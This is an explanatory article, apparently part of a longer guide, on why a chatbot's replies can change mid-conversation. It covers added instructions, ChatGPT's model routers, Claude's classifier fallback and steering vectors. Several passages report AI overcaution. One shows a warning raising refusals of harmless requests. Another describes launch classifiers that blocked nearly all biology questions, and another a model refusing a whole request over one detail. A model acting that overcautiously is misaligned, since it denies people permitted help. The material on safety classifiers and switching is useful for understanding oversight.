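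*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) similarly adds a system message after the conflicting user message in one of its test conditions. The added message contains a warning to follow the higher-ranking instruction and still answer the user's task. Without the instruction to answer the task, a model might refuse the whole request when only one detail was a problem.

A model can also apply an instruction too broadly. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that system prompts mainly shift a model's overall tendency to respond one way and have less effect on its ability to tell cases apart. Suppose a chatbot refuses 80 of 100 dangerous requests about chemicals and 5 of 100 harmless ones. After the operator adds a warning, it refuses 95 of the dangerous requests and 20 of the harmless ones. The standard measure of discrimination is d′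 = z(dangerous requests refused) − z(harmless requests refused), where z converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve. Here d′ is about 2.5 both before and after the warning, so the chatbot is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Dana's question about soap could easily be one of the 15 extra harmless requests refused.

An extra instruction can make a model seem less intelligent. When Mittal added a formatting rule, DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 78% to 68%, and o4-mini's accuracy on single maths problems fell from 93% to 86%. The paper's abstract reports a fall from 93% to 27% for o4-mini, but the 27% is for sets of three problems, so the comparison mixes the effect of the rule with that of a harder task. Even the smaller losses could make a user suspect a switch to a weaker model.

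In other cases, the model attributes the text to the wrong source. An instruction at the end of Dana's message has the same role label as her own words, so the model may answer as though she had written it. The label can also be lost before the text reaches the model. Gemma-3-27B's format has no separate system role and puts system text in the user's turn. This may be why Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the system label made almost no difference to that model.

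A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a genuine instruction as an attack. Claude could reject the long-conversation reminder because it arrives in the user's message, where Anthropic's prompts warn that tags may be forged. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may also ignore a system message placed directly after a tool result. For these two models, Anthropic tells developers to put operator notices in a separate system message, never in the same block of text as the user's words. If a model ignores an added instruction, the reply stays the same, so an unchanged reply does not prove that nobody added one.

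Finally, the model may talk about the instruction when it was only supposed to follow it. Fitzgerald describes conversations about reminders, and some experimental evidence also shows this behavior. When Xiang increased a small model's attention to its system prompt, the share of outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. But Xiang had forced the model to write to a fixed length, and much of this text was filler after the story had ended. In conversations where the model could stop naturally, such remarks were no more common than usual in the later turns. If a model mentions a reminder unprompted, that is a useful clue that the context contains one. A mention is much weaker evidence if the user has already brought up the subject.

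## Sending a turn to another model

The operator of Dana's chatbot could also leave the context unchanged and have a different model answer her question about lye. ChatGPT and Claude have both switched models mid-conversation, but for different reasons and lengths of time.

### How a router chooses a model

The router is the software that decides which model answers. It can base the decision on the newest message, on everything in the context, or on facts outside the conversation, such as how many messages the user has sent in the past three hours. Dana's lye question can still trigger a switch when she asks about lavender at turn 9 if the router reads the whole context, but not if it reads only the newest message.

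A provider may send easy questions to a fast, cheap model and hard ones to a model that reasons before answering. It may send conversations about sensitive subjects, such as a user's distress, to a model it considers better at handling them. If it is worried that someone could misuse a very capable model, for example to write malware, it may send the request to a less capable one. A user who has used up an allowance may get a smaller model until the allowance resets, whatever the conversation is about.

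These switches would look different to Dana. A switch for difficulty would probably make the reply slower and more thorough, and a switch for a sensitive subject would mostly change its tone. After a switch to a less capable model, the reply might still be friendly but contain more mistakes. A usage limit would have caused the change at turn 8 even if she had asked about lavender.

The router usually chooses a model before the reply begins. A classifier can also stop a model partway through its reply, and a second model then either starts again or continues from the words already written. For later turns, the router can make a new decision for every message or use sticky routing, which keeps the conversation on the model that took over.

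### ChatGPT's router of August 2025

OpenAI made routing a central part of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, explains that GPT-5 was a group of models, including a main version, a reasoning version and a smaller, faster "mini" version of each. A router chose among them according to the request, but many users took GPT-5 for a single model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess", and the router was meant to spare users the choice.

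After GPT-5 launched, users missed the older models, developers complained of worse performance, and some people suspected OpenAI of passing off cheap models as expensive ones. OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing, raised usage limits and brought back GPT-4o, the main earlier model. Faulty routing may therefore have caused some of the complaints about quality, though people who disliked GPT-5 itself would have complained too.

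Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, suggested to Goldman that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and combined the results, which could produce subtle contradictions. He could not confirm this. Even without such splitting, a chatbot can seem to lose ability from one message to the next if the router sends turn 5 to a reasoning model and turn 6 to a mini model, though the user chose "GPT-5" for both.

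Within days, OpenAI added a menu of modes to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes one automatic mode and two manual ones. Users could now avoid switches based on difficulty by choosing Fast or Thinking.

### The safety router of September 2025

Even when users chose a mode manually, ChatGPT still switched models for other reasons. In a blog post on 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would route conversations showing "acute distress" to its reasoning models. On 27 September, users on X reported that ChatGPT was sending some of their messages to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not documented. They found the name in data that ChatGPT's servers send to the browser with each reply but that the page does not normally display.

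The next day, one of these users published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), which examined 48 exchanges to see which messages had gone to the safety model. Few people would see acute distress in the examples. One was a pleased remark to a persona the user had named Nexus, and another was a question about how Nexus's view differed from the language model's.

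Lex also compares two similar requests. The selected model, GPT-5, answered "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." Lex concludes that personal framing triggered the switch. The pair is suggestive, but the second message adds both praise and a name, and the two requests may have followed different conversations. A router that reads earlier turns could have reacted to those instead. Sending both messages several times after an identical conversation would have been a stronger test.

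The analysis gives good evidence that the router acted on some harmless messages. It does not show how often this happened to other people, because all 48 exchanges came from one user's testing of a persona. Lex also accuses OpenAI of deliberately policing personal relationships with the chatbot, but a classifier with a low threshold for emotional language would produce the same examples without such a policy.

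Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Turley wrote that OpenAI had started testing the system, which might switch models mid-chat when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He compared it to the existing routing for questions that need extra thought. He said the router decided separately for each message, the switch away from the default model was temporary, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

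Turley's description is broader than the one OpenAI published on 2 September, as The Decoder also noted. Many conversations are emotional without showing acute distress. OpenAI had disclosed in advance that it would route some conversations for safety, but users could not have inferred from that announcement that a compliment might trigger a switch.

Paying users objected most strongly to losing the model they had selected. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the routing off and could not easily see when a switch had happened. One user called the model menu "basically UI theater". Nield compared their experience to having parental controls on a television in a house without children. A label on each rerouted reply would have answered the complaint about secrecy, but people who wanted GPT-4o to answer personal messages would still have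 been unhappy.

Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI intervened after some ChatGPT models validated users' delusions when they should have redirected the conversation. The parents of a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT were also suing the company. Bellan names GPT-5-thinking as the model that took over, because OpenAI considered it the best equipped for such conversations. In Lex's data, the model is listed as gpt-5-chat-safety. OpenAI may have been testing more than one replacement model, or gpt-5-chat-safety may be an internal label for a version of GPT-5.

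OpenAI soon changed the target model. According to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), which gives the company's position in October, sensitive parts of conversations would go to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI said it did this to provide helpful responses more quickly. Users might have noticed the earlier switch to a reasoning model because such models often pause before answering, but a switch between two fast models need not cause a delay.

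### Routing in ChatGPT in late 2026

For most of the following year, ChatGPT could still change models when a question was hard. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, from June 2026, explains that a user who selected Instant might get an answer from Thinking. ChatGPT did not always show when it had reasoned briefly, so the user could miss the switch. Paying users could turn off automatic switching in the Configure menu. According to OpenAI, administrators of company workspaces could also send these requests to a smaller reasoning model, so two people at different companies could ask the same question and get answers from different models.

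By late November 2026, users mostly chose the amount of thinking themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT Business has a setting that lets Instant use extra thinking automatically, but Plus and Pro subscribers on the web don't have it. Even when the amount of thinking changes, the model often stays the same. With GPT-6 selected, GPT-6 Sol handles every level from Instant to Extra High. Free users get the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for both ordinary and harder questions. A sudden change in ability is therefore less likely to come from routing by difficulty than it was in 2025.

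In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also tried to bring the tone of Instant and Thinking closer together, so that moving to a higher effort would not feel like switching modes. If this worked, a jump in tone is now a slightly better sign that something other than the thinking level has changed.

How ChatGPT now handles emotional conversations is less clear. OpenAI's November guide covers thinking levels and usage limits but doesn't mention the safety router or say whether it still operates. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes updates that detect subtle signs of risk as they build over a conversation. OpenAI could act on those signs through routing, an added instruction or the model's own training. In any of these cases, the message that changes the replies may look harmless on its own.

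OpenAI describes handling dangerous requests differently from Anthropic. It scans certain GPT-5.6 conversations and blocks unsafe output while the model is writing. Its user guide warns that ChatGPT may refuse some biological and cybersecurity requests or check them further. The user would then see a refusal or an interrupted answer, which is easier to recognise than a complete answer from an unnamed model.

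### Usage limits, account checks and a routing fault

A usage limit can change the model at any point in a conversation. In June 2026, ChatGPT Plus and Go users could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which ChatGPT switched them to a mini model until the limit reset. In November, when subscribers to the $200 Pro plan used up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance, ChatGPT automatically switched them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its Medium level. OpenAI displays the reset time when it knows it.

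An old conversation can also change models because the original has been retired. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5 models from ChatGPT in February 2026, it warned that existing chats would continue on newer equivalents and that the output might differ. If Dana had started her soap conversation in January and returned to it in March, a new model could have answered turn 8 even if no router had evaluated her question.

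Lack of capacity is less likely to cause a hidden switch. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access*, ChatGPT may show a message that the selected model is at capacity and ask the user to try another. The same guide lists reasons for restricting an account, including suspected violations of the terms of use, failed login attempts and recent subscription changes. Suspicious activity can lead to what OpenAI calls a "temporary downgrade".

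In the summer of 2026, users in the OpenAI forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* reported that they had selected GPT-5.6 Pro, but the data sent with their replies named GPT-5.5 mini. The menu still displayed Pro, and they saw no warning or reset time. One user sent the same difficult prompt in five new conversations, one for each level, and ranked the answers before learning which was which. Pro came last, below Instant. A single prompt is weak evidence because answers vary by chance, but the result agrees with the model name in the data.

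At least two things seem to have gone wrong. A user's forum post, *August 26 Update*, reports second-hand that OpenAI acknowledged and fixed a fault that had moved about 3% of Pro and Thinking turns to GPT-5.5 mini by mistake. If the fault had affected turns at random, three replies in a row would have come from mini only 27 times in a million (0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03). Several subscribers described getting mini almost every time for weeks, so either the fault was concentrated on particular accounts or something else caused their switches.

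OpenAI's closing reply in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* supports the second possibility. The company wrote that it may temporarily limit access to some models because of account activity, even on a paid subscription, and that it could not give details of the checks. Access can return to normal once the activity stops. A user with this problem should get the same weak replies in every new chat on the account, whatever the subject, and rewording a message would not help.

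### Claude's fallback

Anthropic's main form of routing is fallback, which reruns a declined request on another model. It applies to the company's most capable models and is meant to keep some of their abilities away from people who might misuse them. Classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar checks for Opus 5 and 5.5. The replacement model depends on the request's subject and the original model.

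| Subject of the flagged request | From a Fable model | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both helpful and harmful uses, such as virology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| A narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

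Each model's biology safeguards depend on what it can do. Anthropic judges Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to serious biological risk, so it lets Opus 5 answer biology questions under safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is better at biology and has stricter classifiers, so a user who moves to it from Opus 5 may start to see switches on questions that never caused one before.

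The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including memory, uploaded files, web search results and material from connected services. Dana could ask an innocent question about soap and trigger a switch because a search result discussed poisons. For the Opus models, Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" when it refines the safeguards, so two people who send the same message may be treated differently.

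When a classifier blocks a request in a Claude app, the app reruns it on the other model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. The model picker stays on the replacement for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If Dana's chatbot were Claude Fable and a classifier had flagged her question about lye, she should have seen the notice at turn 8. If she didn't, this kind of fallback is unlikely to explain the stiff reply.

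Changing back does not always work, because the request that caused the switch is still in the conversation and the classifier will read it again at the next turn. Anthropic suggests editing that message before trying again. If Dana doesn't edit it, she might select Fable at turn 9, ask about lavender, and be switched back to Opus because of her request at turn 8.

Users can turn off automatic switching in the Capabilities section of Settings. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a less capable model. The classifiers keep running, so the setting prevents the model from changing without the user's decision but does not give access to the blocked answer.

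### Fallback in products built on Claude

Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up fallback themselves; otherwise, a declined request comes back as a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a default mode, in which Anthropic picks the replacement according to the subject, and a manual one, in which the developer lists up to three models to try in order. Anthropic's servers report to the developer's software which model answered, but the developer decides whether to tell the user. If Dana is using a small company's soap-making assistant and sees no notice, she can infer very little about whether another model answered.

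Only a refusal by a classifier triggers Anthropic's fallback. If the requested model is overloaded or the developer has reached a rate limit, the software receives an error. If the replacement model is overloaded, the software receives the original refusal. A developer could write separate code that switches models when the servers are busy.

A classifier can decline a request before the model has written anything or stop it partway through the reply. If the product was streaming the stopped reply to the user word by word, the replacement model receives the text written so far and continues from there. Dana could then read two paragraphs by one model and a third by another. If the product shows only complete replies, the servers drop the unfinished text and the replacement starts from the beginning. A change of manner in the middle of a reply may therefore be a sign of fallback, and an instruction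 added between turns would not explain it.

After a switch, Anthropic's servers use sticky routing: they record which model answered and send later requests in that conversation straight to it. This way, the developer doesn't keep paying for attempts that the classifier would probably decline again. The record contains the model's name and a hash, a short code computed from the text of the conversation so far. The servers keep it for about an hour.

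Anthropic describes sticky routing as best-effort and warns developers that the original model may be tried again at any time. Suppose the assistant switches from Fable to Opus at turn 8, and Dana then leaves for two hours. When she returns, the record will have expired and Fable will get the next request. Fable may answer it, or the classifier may decline again because the lye question is still in the context. Developers can also run the fallback from their own software and keep a conversation on the replacement for as long as they like.

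Agents make the pattern harder to follow because some requests within a turn may come from subagents, extra model calls that handle part of a task. The fallback setting does not carry over to calls made while a tool is running, so developers must set it for each one. A research agent could write its final answer with Fable after a subagent did some of the reading with Opus, or after a subagent received a refusal and returned nothing.

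### False alarms

Anthropic chose to accept many mistaken switches when it launched Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at first, rather than hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. As a result, even a question as simple as what protein is could lead to a downgrade in the week of the release.

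Anthropic argues that its classifiers need to be this broad because useful and dangerous biology can look the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, worked with toxic components of snake venom. Someone who wanted to build a weapon could describe the work as medical research. A classifier that catches such disguised requests will also catch many honest ones, and Anthropic adds a safety margin by blocking some requests that are very probably harmless.

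To narrow the margin, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, described harmless uses in more detail and consulted experts. It then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the August 2026 update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users should see far fewer switches when they ask about symptoms, lab results or school biology.

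The 85% figure counts all biology-related fallbacks, so it does not show what share of the remaining switches are mistakes. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research, but does not say how many it misses. Researchers in virology, toxicology and drug design can still expect frequent switches, and Anthropic does not recommend the Fable models for professional work in those fields.

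The date and platform also matter when investigating an old conversation. The update reached the Claude apps and Anthropic's developer platform on 6 August, while Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services were to get it later. For a while, the same question to the same model could cause a switch on one service and get a normal answer on another.

Cybersecurity probably still produces more false positives than biology. When Anthropic's classifiers decline a request before any output, the company charges the developer if the subject is biology, frontier model development or the extraction of reasoning, but not if it is cybersecurity. It explains that the categories it charges for have the lowest rates of false positives. It also tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates during routine security work.

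### One odd reply or a lasting change

The September 2025 router and Claude's fallback should produce different patterns over several turns. Suppose a classifier reacts to Dana's question about lye at turn 8, she asks about lavender at turn 9, and she returns to lye at turn 10. The table shows which model would probably answer at each turn.

| Kind of routing | Turn 9, lavender | Turn 10, lye | Two hours later, lavender |
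|---|---|---|---|
| New decision for each message, as in ChatGPT's safety router | Usual model | Second model, if the classifier reacts again | Usual model |
| Fallback in a Claude app | Second model | Second model | Second model, unless Dana changes it back |
| Fallback through Anthropic's interface with sticky routing | Second model | Second model | Usual model tries first, but the classifier may decline again |
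| Usage limit with a three-hour reset | Smaller model | Smaller model | Depends on when the limit resets |

Per-message routing can still look permanent if almost every message triggers the safety router, as may happen when someone spends an hour talking about a bereavement. The user could check by asking a routine question, such as how to convert ounces to grams. If the chatbot then returned to its old manner, that would be consistent with per-message routing, but the change of subject alone could also explain it.

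A false alarm does more harm the longer the switch lasts. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of turns at random, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 50-turn conversation is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. On average, half a turn goes to the wrong model if the router decides each turn separately, but about 11 turns do if the first false alarm moves the rest of the conversation. Real false alarms are not random, because a classifier that rereads the same context tends to repeat its mistakes, but the comparison helps explain why one misjudged message can spoil a long Claude session.

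A repeated routing mistake can also make the pattern in the table harder to recognize. If the classifier reads the whole context, it reads the lye question again when Dana asks about lavender at turn 9, so even a router that decides afresh each turn may choose the second model again. Dana could remove the lye question from the context by asking about lavender in a new chat. Chatty replies there would rule out an account restriction or a usage limit still in force, since either would also apply in the new chat.

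## What the second model receives and why it answers differently

Suppose Dana's soap assistant runs on Claude Fable 5.1, and a classifier wrongly flags her question about lye as dangerous biology. Claude Opus 5 writes the eighth reply instead. Opus 5 had no part in the conversation until then, but the request it receives contains Dana's eight messages, Fable's seven replies and the results of any web searches, so it can use her name and refer back to the yoghurt pots. It usually receives the same system prompt too, although a product with a separate prompt for each model, such as the Claude apps, may replace the prompt when the model changes.

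### What the second model doesn't receive

Opus 5 does not receive Fable's reasoning. That reasoning is in thinking blocks, which Anthropic encrypts and the developer's software sends back with each request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a model can use thinking blocks from only some other models, and no permitted fallback model can read blocks from the model that refused. Anthropic's servers drop the unreadable blocks without reporting an error. Fable may have worked out at turn 5 that Dana wanted hard bars and not liquid soap, which needs a different kind of lye. If it never said so in a reply, Opus 5 has to work that out again.

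Moving to a more capable model tends to preserve the reasoning. Every Claude model can read reasoning blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those lines. Fable 5 can read Opus 5's blocks, but not the reverse. Fallback usually moves to a less capable model, so it loses the reasoning.

A conversation can lose its earlier reasoning even if the model stays the same, because Anthropic ties the reasoning blocks of some newer models, including Fable 5.2, to an account. If Dana's assistant ran on Fable 5.2 and the operator moved her conversation to an unlinked account, such as one at another cloud service, the model would continue without that reasoning.

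An injected instruction can also disappear. Haiku 4.5 is not on AWS's list of models that accept mid-conversation system messages, so if the operator's own router picks it, the software has to leave those messages out. Haiku would then never receive the line asking for formal safety information, and Dana might find the chatbot friendlier after the switch for that reason alone.

If the classifier stops Fable partway through a streamed reply, Opus 5 continues from the visible text, but Anthropic does not pass on the reasoning or tool calls behind it. For example, if Fable stopped after "For a kilo of olive oil you will need", Opus 5 would have to supply the number without Fable's calculation. If the reply isn't streamed, Opus 5 doesn't receive the partial text either.

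The new model can't use the prompt cache either, because the cache holds numbers computed with the first model's weights, which differ from its own. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) describes a way to convert these numbers between two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 and tests it on 100 conversations of about 15 turns. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, its accuracy fell behind its normal level by about a third of a percentage point per turn. The test covered a single pair of closely related models, so it is weak evidence that the method would work between models as different as Fable and Opus.

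### Why the same text gets a different reply

Even if nothing were lost, Opus 5 would assign different probabilities to the possible replies. A model calculates these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training, and no two models have the same training. One may have learned to put safety information before quantities, and another to answer the question first. They may refuse different requests, and the one trained on more recent text may know about newer products. They may also give the system prompt different priority, so the same instruction can strongly affect one model and barely affect the other.

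A model also responds differently to its own writing. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five open-weight models process one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. The researchers measured the entropy of each model's predictions for the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible token, and a higher H means the model is less certain. Every model was most certain when processing its own answers, though the difference was essentially zero for models with about 2 billion parameters. For models with about 70 billion parameters, it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms), equivalent to choosing among 1.1 to 1.5 times as many equally likely tokens. After a switch, a large model's wording may therefore be slightly less predictable than if it had written the whole conversation, but the effect seems too small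 to explain a reply as different as Dana's.

### Why the change can be hard to notice

The transcript labels Fable's replies "assistant", as it would Opus 5's own, and need not include any notice of the switch. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that models asked only to continue a conversation almost never pointed out that someone else had written an assistant turn, although some could often tell when asked directly. So Opus 5 probably won't tell Dana that it has taken over.

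The new model may also imitate the old one. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) tested this with eight-turn conversations based on 200 requests from real users. Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first four replies, and a cheaper model wrote the rest. A classifier trained to recognise 11 models by their writing then checked the cheaper model's first reply. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had written the whole conversation, the classifier could tell 97% of the time that the reply was not Sonnet's. When DeepSeek had taken over from Sonnet, this fell to 72%. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it fell from 87% to 54%. DeepSeek was much easier to recognise after taking over from Sol, at 92%.

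Across ten pairs of models, the switch raised the classifier's log-odds for the first model by 6.5 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 680. The classifier could still identify many of the replacements because an increase of that size raises odds of one in a million only to about one in 1,500.

The second model was mainly copying style. When Tian had a third model reword the earlier replies, the 6.5-point effect shrank by 2.7 to 4.3 points, depending on which model did the rewording. When the rewording was in the third model's own style, the new replies moved towards that style instead. Very little of this was word-for-word copying, as only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies also appeared in the earlier conversation. Formatting mattered most when a smaller model from the same company took over. In those pairs, removing headings, bold text and similar formatting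 from the earlier replies reduced the effect by 63%.

The imitation was strongest at the beginning of a reply. It weakened within a turn or two of the switch, though Tian could still measure it at turn 12. A much weaker effect remained when the user moved on to an unrelated task. A switch can therefore look like gradual drift. The second model's opening paragraph can sound familiar, and its next few replies increasingly different.

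Tian's main experiment used scripted user messages. With messages from real conversations, the effect went in the same direction, but in two of the four pairs tested it was about half as large or smaller. Some models also imitated the previous model less than others did. When Sonnet and Sol continued conversations that open-weight models had started, their log-odds moved by 4.0 and 0.2, respectively. When open-weight models took over from Sonnet and Sol, their log-odds moved by 6.8 to 12.9. If Dana's second model imitated as little as Sol, she would probably notice its own style straight away.

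### How a switch affects accuracy

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tried every pairing of nine models. The first model wrote every reply except the last, and the second wrote the last. They compared that reply with the one the second model gave when it had written all the earlier replies itself. They used 200 conversations from each of two tests, one in which the user kept adding rules and one with questions about a passage.

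On the rules test, inheriting another model's conversation changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points. GPT-5 nano gained 13 points when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose earlier replies gave it a good format to continue. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about 8 points when it took over from GPT-5 nano. On the passage test, the largest changes were about 4 points in either direction. The passage was still in the context, but the second model sometimes stuck with a mistake in the earlier answers instead of checking the passage. Of the 72 pairings in each test, 18 showed a statistically significant effect on the rules test and 16 on the passage test, whereas chance alone would produce about four per test.

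A user compares the new reply with what the first model would have written, which these figures don't measure. On the passage test, the results imply that Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.78 out of 1 when it answered throughout. When GPT-5 nano took over for the last question, the score was about 0.70, barely above the 0.69 it got alone. Changing the model therefore affected the score far more than inheriting the conversation did.

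The inherited text matters more in long tasks. In *The Handoff Tax*, a study of 58,000 runs, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through coding tasks. They tested switches in both directions and varied whether the new model received the old one's transcript, but always left the edited files in place. The table shows the share of tasks solved for one of the two pairs of models. The figures for a model working alone differ between the rows because the two directions used different sets of tasks.

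| Switch | Second model alone | Second model takes over with the transcript | Second model takes over without the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Opus 4.7 | 79% | 69% | 72% |
| Opus 4.7 to the weaker Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 66% | 61% |

Opus did worse after taking over from Haiku than when it worked alone, and removing Haiku's transcript helped a little. Haiku did better after taking over from Opus, but got the full benefit only when it could see Opus's transcript. The GPT models showed the same pattern, except that removing the weaker model's transcript helped the stronger model much more. Each task ran only once under each condition, so small differences such as 69% against 72% could be due to chance.

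A model can pick up habits from the history it inherits from another model. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the history of a larger model that had been doing a series of shopping tasks. The small model then wrote more detailed search queries, and its success rate rose by about 35 percentage points. When the larger model inherited the small one's history, it mentioned the budget less often and checked its work less. The pattern remained when the researchers compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures, so the quality of the inherited results does not fully explain it.

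A chat is different because the user often supplies important details late. Ganz and colleagues also ran 535 tasks in which the user revealed the requirements over several turns. Switching to the stronger Claude model recovered 86% of the quality gap between the two, while switching to the weaker one preserved only 31%. The model that wrote the final answer was the first to have all the requirements, so its ability mattered most. If Dana's assistant moves to a weaker model just as she asks for the full recipe, Fable's seven good replies may not help much.

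Even when the model doesn't change, its earlier replies have a modest effect on average. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* replaced models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 conversations, and the final score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But among 237 conversations chosen because they had gone badly, 64% had at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. After a switch, one bad answer inherited from the first model could likewise do much more damage than the averages suggest.

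The evidence on switching is recent and covers few kinds of conversation. Tian measured writing style, and the other three switching experiments measured success at tasks. None measured warmth or caution, the qualities that changed in Dana's eighth reply.

### Returning to the first model

Suppose Dana switches back to Fable at turn 10. Fable now receives Opus 5's replies from turns 8 and 9, labeled the same way as its own, along with Opus 5's thinking blocks. It can also use its own earlier reasoning again, because Anthropic left Fable's thinking blocks out of what Opus 5 received but did not delete them from the developer's copy. That reasoning is permanently lost only if the developer's software removed it.

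The exception is a reply that a classifier interrupted, where Anthropic has developers keep the visible text but discard the reasoning from before the handoff. Fable would then have its reasoning from turns 1 to 7 but not from its unfinished attempt at turn 8. If the software left out a system message for the second model, it has to restore that message when the first model returns. Otherwise the history no longer matches the thinking blocks, and the request can fail.

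Fable would probably go back to answering mostly as it had before, much as it would after an added instruction expired. But if Opus 5 had refused to discuss lye, Fable might be more likely to refuse at turn 10. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) tested a Llama model on the same questions after different earlier replies and found that refusals and flattery carried over to the next answer more than factual errors did, although the test did not involve a second model.

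Choi and colleagues come closest to testing a return directly. They alternated a weaker and a stronger model over four stages of a task and scored the last three. The stronger model handled only one of the scored stages when it went first, and two when it went second. Even so, starting with the stronger model gave the better score in seven of eight comparisons, including 45.6% against 23.5% for one pair on the shopping tasks. A good start clearly helped, but partly because a wrong purchase in the first stage could spoil the later ones. In all 16 comparisons, scores were better when the stronger model took over with a summary of the weaker model's work and its own work intact than when it received the full history.

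### Comparing an added instruction with a switch

A switch takes more time and computation than an instruction added at the end of the context, because the new model can't use the old model's cache. If a classifier declined the request before any output, Dana's wait for the first word also includes the failed attempt. Anthropic gives developers a credit on most fallbacks so that they don't pay to cache the conversation twice. Switching can still make long tasks expensive. In the experiment by Ganz and colleagues, switching from Haiku to Opus with the full transcript cost $1.61 per task, compared with $0.72 for using Opus from the start.

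A model switch, like an added instruction, can last for a single turn. In Claude Code, a skill (a saved set of instructions) can specify a different model for one turn, and the usual model returns at the user's next prompt.

| | Added instruction | Switch to another model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The context | The model, and often part of the context |
| What may be lost | Usually nothing if the text goes at the end | Reasoning the new model can't read, unsupported system messages, the prompt cache |
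| How broad the change is | Mostly what the instruction covers, though it can affect other behaviour | Knowledge, ability, caution and style together, though imitation can hide the change in style |
| How it ends | The text expires or leaves the context, or a later instruction overrides it | The product or user selects the first model again, which then reads the second model's replies |
| Extra time and computation | Only the added text | The whole conversation, plus any declined attempt |

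## Altering the same model without switching it

The provider could also have changed how Dana's usual model computes its replies, without changing the text the model received. Adding a steering vector, switching on an adapter or changing the model's reasoning effort could each have led to the stiff reply about lye.

### Steering vectors

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at a chosen layer:

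h → h + αv

Steering replaces h, the activations for one token, with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets how strongly it is applied. If each token had only two activations, with h = (2, −1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, the new activations would be (5, 3). The later layers use these new activations, which changes the probabilities for the next token. The weights and the prompt stay the same.

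To build a vector for caution, a researcher runs the model on one set of prompts that produces cautious replies and another that produces carefree ones. The vector is the average activations for the first set minus the average for the second. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) uses this method and adds a second model to discard replies that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour.

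Researchers differ on which tokens to steer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add the vector at every token of the prompt and the reply. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, add it only after the prompt, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) proposes adding it only while the model processes the prompt. Steering Dana's earlier turns, rather than only the new reply, would make those turns' cached results unusable and could delay the reply.

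### Adapters

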